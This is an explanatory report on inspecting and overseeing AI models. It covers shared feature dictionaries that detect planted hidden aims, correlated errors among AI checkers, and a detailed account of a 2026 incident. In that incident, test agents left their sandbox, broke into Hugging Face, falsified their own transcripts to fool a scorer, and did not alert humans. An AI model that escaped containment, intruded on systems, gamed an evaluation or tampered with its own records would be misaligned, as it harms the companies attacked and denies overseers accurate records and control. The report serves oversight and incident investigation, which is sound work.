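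The activations of a shared feature correlated well across the four models, but partly because training rewarded each model's features for reconstructing the activations of the others. The labels are better evidence, since nothing in training directly rewarded a feature for meaning the same thing in every model. Ognev and colleagues took labels that described a feature clearly in at least one model and tested them on all four. The labels averaged 0.85 for clarity, on a scale where 1 is perfect. However, only 17 per cent of the labels were clear enough to qualify for this test. Separate autoencoders have the same problem, so sharing features between models doesn't cause it, but an inspector would still lack reliable labels for many features.

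A feature's function carried over between models less well than its meaning. Ognev and colleagues scored each labelled feature on how it responds to the input and how it affects the output. These scores correlated between models at only 0.52 and 0.48. So an inspector might find the same "refusal" feature in two models and still have to test separately how much each model's behaviour depends on it.

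The researchers could also add a new model without changing the shared list, by training only that model's encoder and decoder. This worked even for Qwen3.5-2B, which in three of every four blocks replaces ordinary attention with a kind that needs less computation. The shared list captured 97 per cent as much of its activity as an autoencoder trained on that model alone. This result is encouraging for moderate changes in architecture. A looped design sends the running vector through the same layers several times, which allows more computation between written tokens. Inspectors of such a model would also have to choose which pass to measure.

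Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built something closer to an inspection manual. They took five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, trained a dictionary of 65,536 features on four of them (the reference panel), and treated the fifth as a new model to be inspected. A linear fit expresses as much of the new model's activity as possible in the dictionary's features. A separate autoencoder then searches the remainder, which should contain anything peculiar to the new model.

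To test this, Wu and Che planted hidden aims in the new model. One version promoted a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, another defended Ptolemy's astronomy, and a third inserted praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They tested each aim with Mistral and with Qwen as the new model. In all six runs, the planted feature stood out most in the leftover activity. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked twelfth in an ordinary autoencoder and ninth in a dictionary comparing Mistral with one other model. When Wu and Che suppressed the top features, the models' answers no longer showed the planted aims, though they sometimes became generic.

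These planted aims are more conspicuous than most real faults would be. The panel's features described Qwen unusually badly, and in the leftover activity Wu and Che found a group of features they hadn't planted, about emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest, and putting law and order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced Qwen's refusals on a set of political prompts from 100 to 64 per cent, and its law-and-order framing on another set from 100 to 42 per cent. Its answers to 100 questions about subjects like mathematics and cooking hardly changed.

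The other four models all came from Western developers. Wu and Che point out that the same features might have looked ordinary if the panel had included more Chinese models. The main weakness of inspecting by comparison is that a fault shared by every model in the panel counts as normal. This weakness matters a great deal if models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

### Can anyone read a single neuron?

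Researchers turned to autoencoders because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate those concepts before they can study the network.

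Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, rejected it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. Neurons that seemed to mix ideas arbitrarily had often branched out from one idea to related ones. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later to "diy" as well, and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

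Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored and on what counts as "one thing". The second choice matters a lot, and a sceptic could fairly call the definition too loose if it treats "do it yourself" and "iy" as a single job.

Other work partly supports him. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that tracing a model's behaviour through neurons takes no more parts than tracing it through autoencoder features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the running vector. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

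"At once" matters because a neuron could still do unrelated jobs at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the name "John" when the text is about either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects seem unrelated if you look only at the inputs, and an automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John, but the output shows one simple function. *NeuronScope* (2026), by contrast, starts from the view that many neurons respond to several distinct patterns. On three open models, its method of separating those patterns produced explanations that predicted activations better than existing methods that explain a neuron in one pass.

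Linda Linsefors, in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), suggests that both sides may be right about different parts of the model. Linsefors expects models to pack features together in the running vector, where space is scarce, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, an inspector would read the neurons directly and use autoencoders only for the running vector.

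The dispute is also about how many neurons matter. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, reports a test on a model that sends each token through only a few of its blocks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in the chosen experts, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. This suggests an inspector could ignore most neurons most of the time.

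But that was one model, and Tigges and colleagues left alone an additional expert that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per description, a person would need almost 800 hours to read about the neurons behind one token. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons, and AI agents can do much of the reading, but a network with readable parts can still be too big for anyone to understand as a whole.

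### What a common manual could contain

If Cammarata is right, inspectors could describe a model's own neurons instead of paying to train a second network and trusting its approximation. Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to write such descriptions, and a judge model that read one could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. But a neuron that is clear in one model may have no counterpart in another. Inspectors would still need a new list of descriptions for every model trained from scratch, though they could reuse most of it for fine-tuned versions.

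If Cammarata is wrong, inspectors will depend on dictionaries like the shared one or the atlas. They could then reuse labels across companies, which the neuron approach doesn't allow, but they would have to accept that the dictionaries miss some of what happens inside the models. Ognev and colleagues' shared dictionary leaves about 20 per cent of the variation in the models' activations unexplained, and a fault could be in that part.

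In both cases the manual would mostly describe procedures, not the locations of parts. It could cover where to take readings, how to fit each instrument, and how to prove that the instrument works on the model being inspected. Wu and Che's experiment suggests a way to test the instrument. A developer could plant several known faults in a copy of the model, and the inspector would accept the instrument only if it ranked those faults near the top. The ITAAC checks on a finished American reactor work in a similar way.

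The manual should require interventions as well as labels, because function carries over between models less reliably than meaning. In their second study, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Internal readings are therefore worth the effort, since an inspector who only asked such a model questions might have passed it.

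Designers could also make models easier to inspect. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. The model was no larger and the training data were the same. InceptionV1 is an old image classifier, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it suggests that a regulator could reasonably ask how a change of architecture affects what inspectors can interpret.

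*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts work likely to help safety within about 18 months ahead of compiling a complete list of a model's parts. This work includes monitoring a model's internal activity and investigating why it misbehaved. One reason for the change is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only the transcript may miss more. The team can look inside Claude because it works for the company that owns the weights. Outside inspectors can look inside open models, but they need the developer's permission to look inside the most capable models.

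## Independent versions that fail together, in software and in AI models

Transformers from different companies share some internal features, so inspectors can use the same tools on them. But this similarity is a problem when one model checks another's work, because the checker may make the same mistake. Software engineers met a similar problem in the 1970s, when some proposed N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer wins. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, a given pair will fail together on only one input in a million.

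### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

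Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too, though less than one shared failure would be expected by chance.

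Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, and forgot that the angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody, and that testing may remove individual slips and leave shared misconceptions. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been used in an earlier experiment.

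### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading proponent of N-version programming, criticized the experiment, as did three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students working casually, that the problem was too small to allow real diversity, and that 200 tests were too few. In their own experiment with six versions, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance.

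Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the 200 tests only decided which programs entered the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. Their programs also failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They argued that counting identical faults was the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the versions less room to differ. A group led by NASA, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 versions from four universities and also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently.

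The reply is convincing, partly because Knight and Leveson claimed little. They had tested one small problem, said the result might not extend to others, and didn't say that voting was useless. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, and a group of three voting together failed about 40 times. If the failures had been independent, the group would have failed about once. Voting helped a good deal, but an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

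### Diversity in reactor safety systems

Nuclear regulators face this problem in the digital systems that shut down a reactor in an emergency. Designers install several redundant channels so that the system still works if a circuit board in one breaks, but this doesn't help if every channel runs the same faulty software. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the agency's reviewers, warns of common-cause failure if redundant channels have identical requirements or designs, run identical software, or depend on each other in ways nobody has identified. A shared fault could stop all the channels from acting, or make them act when they shouldn't.

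American nuclear rules require designers to protect against this, as far as practical, by using components that differ in design or in how they work. Every reactor must also have two independent ways to control the nuclear reaction, based on different principles, one of which must use control rods. In a pressurized water reactor, the other is usually boron dissolved in the cooling water, which still works if a rod jams.

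The NRC has no numerical threshold for how much diversity is enough. Its staff hold that traditional design analysis can't predict the likelihood of a common-cause software failure, so the applicant has to assume that one happens and work out what the plant would do, using realistic assumptions about everything else. If the result is unacceptable, the design needs another layer of protection. A method for scoring diversity exists, but nobody has benchmarked it, and under the guidance, a score should not be the only justification. In 2023 the NRC's commissioners agreed to let applicants use risk analysis to argue for less diversity, including no separate automatic backup. Regulators elsewhere recognize the same danger but accept various ways of showing that a plant is protected, according to Nuclear Plant Journal (2019).

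### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

N-version programming remained rare partly because it meant paying several teams to write the same program. AI coding agents have made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to agents built on 23 models from several companies and asked for programs in three languages. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

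| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Mean failures per million, three versions voting | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared mistakes. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs had some failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

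Voting helped the agents less than it had helped the students. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs, 11,844 never failed, but the others failed about 416 times each on average, close to the maximum of 419. Voting removed isolated errors, including those of one program that failed 10,469 times by itself. But when two of the three programs shared the main mistake, their wrong answer won the vote.

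*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88 to 91 per cent, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

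### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose an agent's work contains 1,000 faults, and two AI checkers each miss 10 per cent of them. The first checker misses 100. If the second fails independently, it misses 10 of those 100, so 1 per cent of all the faults get past both. If it instead misses 60 of those 100, 6 per cent get past both. Each checker's own miss rate is 10 per cent in both cases, so an inspector who tests them separately can't tell which case applies.

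Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the checkers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the faults, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both shares are 0.1, this becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the 6 per cent in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

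Taking the second checker from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, using probes to read each model's verdict on true and false statements. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for mixed pairs (8.9 per cent against 9.8), and with a second kind of probe the share was slightly higher for mixed pairs.

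The formula helps explain this. For two checkers that each miss 10 per cent, the same drop in correlation would cut the joint misses from 4.2 to 3.3 per cent. If the checker from the other family missed 14 per cent, the joint misses would rise back to 4.1 per cent, so choosing a slightly worse checker can cancel almost all the benefit of diversity.

Using probes to look inside the models didn't make their errors independent either. Gorbett and colleagues found that two probes both accepted the same 9.1 per cent of false statements, compared with 13.3 per cent when they used the models' own yes-or-no answers. The rate was lower because the probes were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers.

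An inspector can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, the inspector could ask two models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, because the two answers contradict each other. But if both answer that 61 is larger and not smaller, they are wrong consistently, and an inspector who doesn't know the right answer can't tell that they share an error.

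### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models that answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 71 models, the average was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent at random. Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so this doesn't prove that the models have a common origin. But models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size.

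Different company names can also mislead an inspector into treating two models as independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues had allowed for company, architecture and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so their measure removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

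similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Goel and colleagues compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and the scores rose with capability. Harder questions explained little of the rise, and their preliminary analysis suggests that switching architectures, for example to Mamba, may not be enough to reverse it. Knight and Leveson's idea about testing may also apply to AI models, with mistakes peculiar to one model disappearing first as developers improve it.

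This similarity also distorts how models judge each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key, and all nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, with 51 per cent to the Qwen model's 41 per cent.

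### Panels of judges

A company might hope to solve this problem with a bigger panel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether it follows from it or contradicts it, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. A standard formula estimates how many independent votes such a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r,

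effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0 per cent and its best member 71.8, and on two other sets of items the best member scored higher than the panel. People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share.

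Correlations between pairs of checkers don't determine how often a larger panel fails together. Suppose three checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 faults, and any two share 60 of their misses. The number that all three miss could be anywhere from 20 to 60. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that a buyer should therefore measure how often every model fails at once, because no vote can pick a right answer that none of them gave. In Chen's test, all 67 models were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs predicted. That is a small number of problems, and it would include any with a mistake in the answer key.

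### When similarity helps and when it hurts

Kohli's judges were wrong about 32 per cent of the time on average. Because their errors are correlated, when one judge gets an item wrong, another has roughly a 59 per cent chance of getting it wrong too. A second judge would therefore catch only about four in ten of the first one's mistakes. But a fault found in one model is a good reason to test the others for it, since they are nearly twice as likely to share it as they would be by chance. If a regulator ordered repairs to the others without testing them, about four in ten of those repairs would be unnecessary. On these figures, models from different companies share too many faults to be independent checks on each other, but not enough for a regulator to treat them as a fleet.

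Copies of one model count as a fleet, but a copy is poor at checking the others' work because it has the same faults. EDF faced a similar trade-off with its reactors' shared designs. A company that uses AI agents has more freedom, because it can run one model throughout its business and use something quite different to check the work.

A check on an AI model should perhaps differ from the model as much as the two ways of controlling a reactor differ from each other. A second language model reads the same text as the first and may be misled by the same sentence. Persuasive wording from the agent doesn't affect a test that runs its code, or a rule in ordinary software that blocks deletions without a user's approval. A person could also check the server's logs instead of the agent's report. These three checks can miss errors too, but they are less likely than a second model to miss the same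 ones as the first.

A regulator could ask a company to plant 1,000 known faults and count how many get past every checker. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so this count could be too low. The regulator could then assume, as the NRC does, that all the checkers have missed a serious fault. If an agent could delete a company's only copy of its records, a backup that the agent can't reach would probably reduce the harm more than a third AI checker.

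## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: investigating AI agents from their records

Some failures will get past every checker, and investigators then have to work out what happened from the records the agents left. They first had to do this on a large scale after an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a more capable research model that it did not plan to release. Agents built on the two models left their test environment, which was supposed to keep them off the internet, and coordinated through an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some also falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI says that it did not intend any of this and that the incident did not affect its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence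 on 20 July that its own agents might be responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

Two reports came out on 26 August, one by OpenAI about its own systems and one by outside researchers. The outside report is the closest thing yet to an accident inquiry into AI agents.

### Three visits to OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was written by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing.

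The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI and ended up spending six, in three visits, because the first data were incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Signs of the break-in | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Same set | About 30% |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in all | Mainly a search for every agent that used the main message board | Just over 90% |

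The investigators found the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six, then repeated the test on a larger sample and arrived at the figure of 30 per cent. A regulator could require this test whenever a company chooses which records to hand over, since it measures what the selection leaves out.

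The extra visits changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third that some agents had succeeded in falsifying their records, so a report written after the two planned days would have missed this.

### What the agents wrote

By the end, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used it, and roughly 700 of those had joined the attack.

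The transcripts suggest that the agents broke in to find information about how they would be scored, rather than to steal the test answers, as early accounts reported. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, though OpenAI wasn't running any such check.

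Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 in helping other agents. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators had no time to check them in detail.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible in this way. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

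As with Air France 447, the records changed the list of remedies. The transcripts suggest that OpenAI should remove impossible tasks and control how agents communicate, as well as protect the answers. It could have concentrated on protecting the answers if the agents had wanted nothing else. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One decided that reporting wasn't its task, and others saw no way to do it. A developer could also give agents a reporting channel and tell them when to use it.

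Agents often acknowledged in writing that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Investigators can seldom tell from cockpit recordings why pilots acted as they did. An agent's written reasons may not be the real ones, but they give investigators a specific explanation to test.

### Thirteen hundred transcripts and three readers

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If each had contained only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed 50 hours to read one transcript and more than 30 working years to read them all.

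The investigators gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of this analysis was wrong. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, but didn't make clear that the act was malicious or deceptive. METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but says the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

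GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents under investigation. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. Even an honest copy may share the blind spots of the agents it is reading about. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view uncritically. Investigators could reduce this problem by having another company's model read the same transcripts, then checking by hand wherever the two models disagree. This wouldn't remove the problem, because models from different companies share many mistakes.

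Anyone with access to the transcripts can confirm by reading one that it contains a falsified entry. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is weaker, because it depends on the AI readers not having missed examples. These readers missed some falsified entries, including those of the agent that had started the message board. They found such entries in 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, and METR expects the true figure to be somewhat higher.

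### Who set the terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That excluded the agents' use of message boards during training since May, and their break-in to more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its plans for repairs. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private version. They state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report.

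Members of Congress thought this was far too little. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the logs. He listed questions he considered unanswered, including how often OpenAI's models had reached the internet without permission, what the exact prompt was, and whether the company had told any government agency. Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The senator added in his letter that researchers had since discovered nearly 20,000 posts, and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a third member, Senator Josh Hawley, had opened an inquiry with 16 questions for Altman. Hawley complained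 that the outside investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed it. In reply, OpenAI told CyberScoop that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

The complaint about a single week is almost right. The agreed period was eighteen days, but nearly every transcript the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. Casar's letter goes further than the evidence when it says that agents altered their records "to avoid detection", which suggests they were hiding from people. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer.

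METR's account is much more favorable. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, raised the limits on how fast they could process data, and let them question nine researchers at a busy time. METR calls the exercise "an excellent precedent". But it also admits that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have this conflict of interest.

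OpenAI seems to have been generous within the limits it set, but those limits kept outsiders from investigating why the company didn't stop the agents sooner, the question that matters most to a regulator. OpenAI itself gives part of the answer. In late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test and an improvised message board. They advised that there was no need to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff investigated, found that agents had taken control of the server, and replaced it. But the leaders in charge of the response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, and testing resumed on 7 July.

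OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. The warning didn't reach the people who needed it, as also happened before Three Mile Island. An accident investigator would have interviewed the people who handled each alarm about what they knew, but METR's agreement with OpenAI ruled out such interviews.

### Transcripts as flight recorders

To be useful, flight recorders must be on every aircraft, record an agreed list of things, resist tampering, survive the accident and be open to independent investigators. OpenAI's records best met the first requirement, because the company had kept transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, for an experimental model it never meant to release. If it had recorded only its commercial products, nobody could have reconstructed most of the attack. Some agents communicated outside the main board, though METR thinks this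 was a small share of the total.

Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between, so the investigators had to estimate them. They checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. With hundreds of agents acting at once, a small error could reverse the order of two events and make an agent that followed others look like an instigator. Aviation regulators specify how often a recorder must sample each measurement, and an AI regulator could just as easily require a time for every action.

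Tampering is the most serious weakness. METR found only small, obvious trial falsifications, and it saw no agent use them to achieve anything further. Well-made falsifications would be harder to find, so METR may have missed the most important ones. Agents also edited log files they could reach, but this didn't affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Developers should therefore store the record where agents can't reach it and keep a second record from another source for comparison. Flight investigators make this kind of comparison when they check the data recorder against radar. In July the second source was Hugging Face, and OpenAI could link the two companies' investigations because both had found the same stolen credentials and outside account.

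The record was incomplete. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because the agents' computing environments had restarted and lost recent activity. When OpenAI replaced the server in early July, the new one started without the old messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but METR's investigators saw only one transcript from before the change. By 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the main message board, agents had gained enough control to alter it, though METR thinks they probably didn't.

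No outside investigator had a right to any of these records. METR's team worked from what OpenAI chose to provide and could not search the company's systems directly.

### Running the same model again

An investigator who has a model's weights and a transcript can return a copy of the model to almost any point in the record, change one thing and see what the copy does. Crash investigators cannot put the same pilots back in the same cockpit with no memory of the accident.

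Suppose investigators restarted 100 agents from the moment each discovered the message board, running each one 50 times with its original, impossible task and 50 times with a task it could complete. If the agents joined the attack in 90 per cent of the runs with impossible tasks and 10 per cent of the runs with possible ones, the impossible tasks were a major cause. The investigators could then change the instructions or remove the other agents' messages. Because a model's output is partly random, repeated runs show whether a decision was typical or a fluke.

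METR couldn't run this kind of experiment on the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it left open whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question that reruns are well suited to answer. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage, so investigators could still run the model later in a better-protected environment.

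OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while attempting the same hacking tasks. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, which suggests that the set-up mattered a great deal. But a hundredfold drop from, say, one agent in 100 would still leave one in 10,000 misbehaving, which isn't negligible when the July tests involved tens of thousands of agents.

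OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident, so an attack the system's designers had never seen would be a better test. The system also works only while models reason in text that people can read.

Reruns also have limits. The agents in July were reacting to hundreds of other agents and to live systems on the internet, which a laboratory can reproduce only roughly. The model might also detect the reconstruction and behave differently.

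### What the law required

Three American states require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. One of these requires the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

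The fourth category covers incidents in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wrote in July that the break-in might not qualify. METR later found that agents falsified records and often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, which strengthens the case on deception. The developer could still argue that fooling an imaginary scorer is different from subverting the company's monitoring. The tests were designed to measure hacking skill, not deception, so the incident probably meets the condition about testing. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet because nobody was hurt and the financial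 damage was limited. California officials said the incident fell short of the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

Under the fourth category, a developer also has to determine whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether it must report. In this case, outside investigators needed three visits to establish that agents had falsified records. Aviation rules avoid this problem by requiring reports of events that anyone can recognize, such as an engine failure, whatever the cause. An equivalent rule for AI might cover any agent that reaches the internet from an environment meant to be sealed, which would have required OpenAI to file a report in May.

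The state laws require a report to contain little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena add that some of these laws limit what a state may share from companies' assessments of the models they use internally, even though the federal government would be the main actor in a national security emergency.

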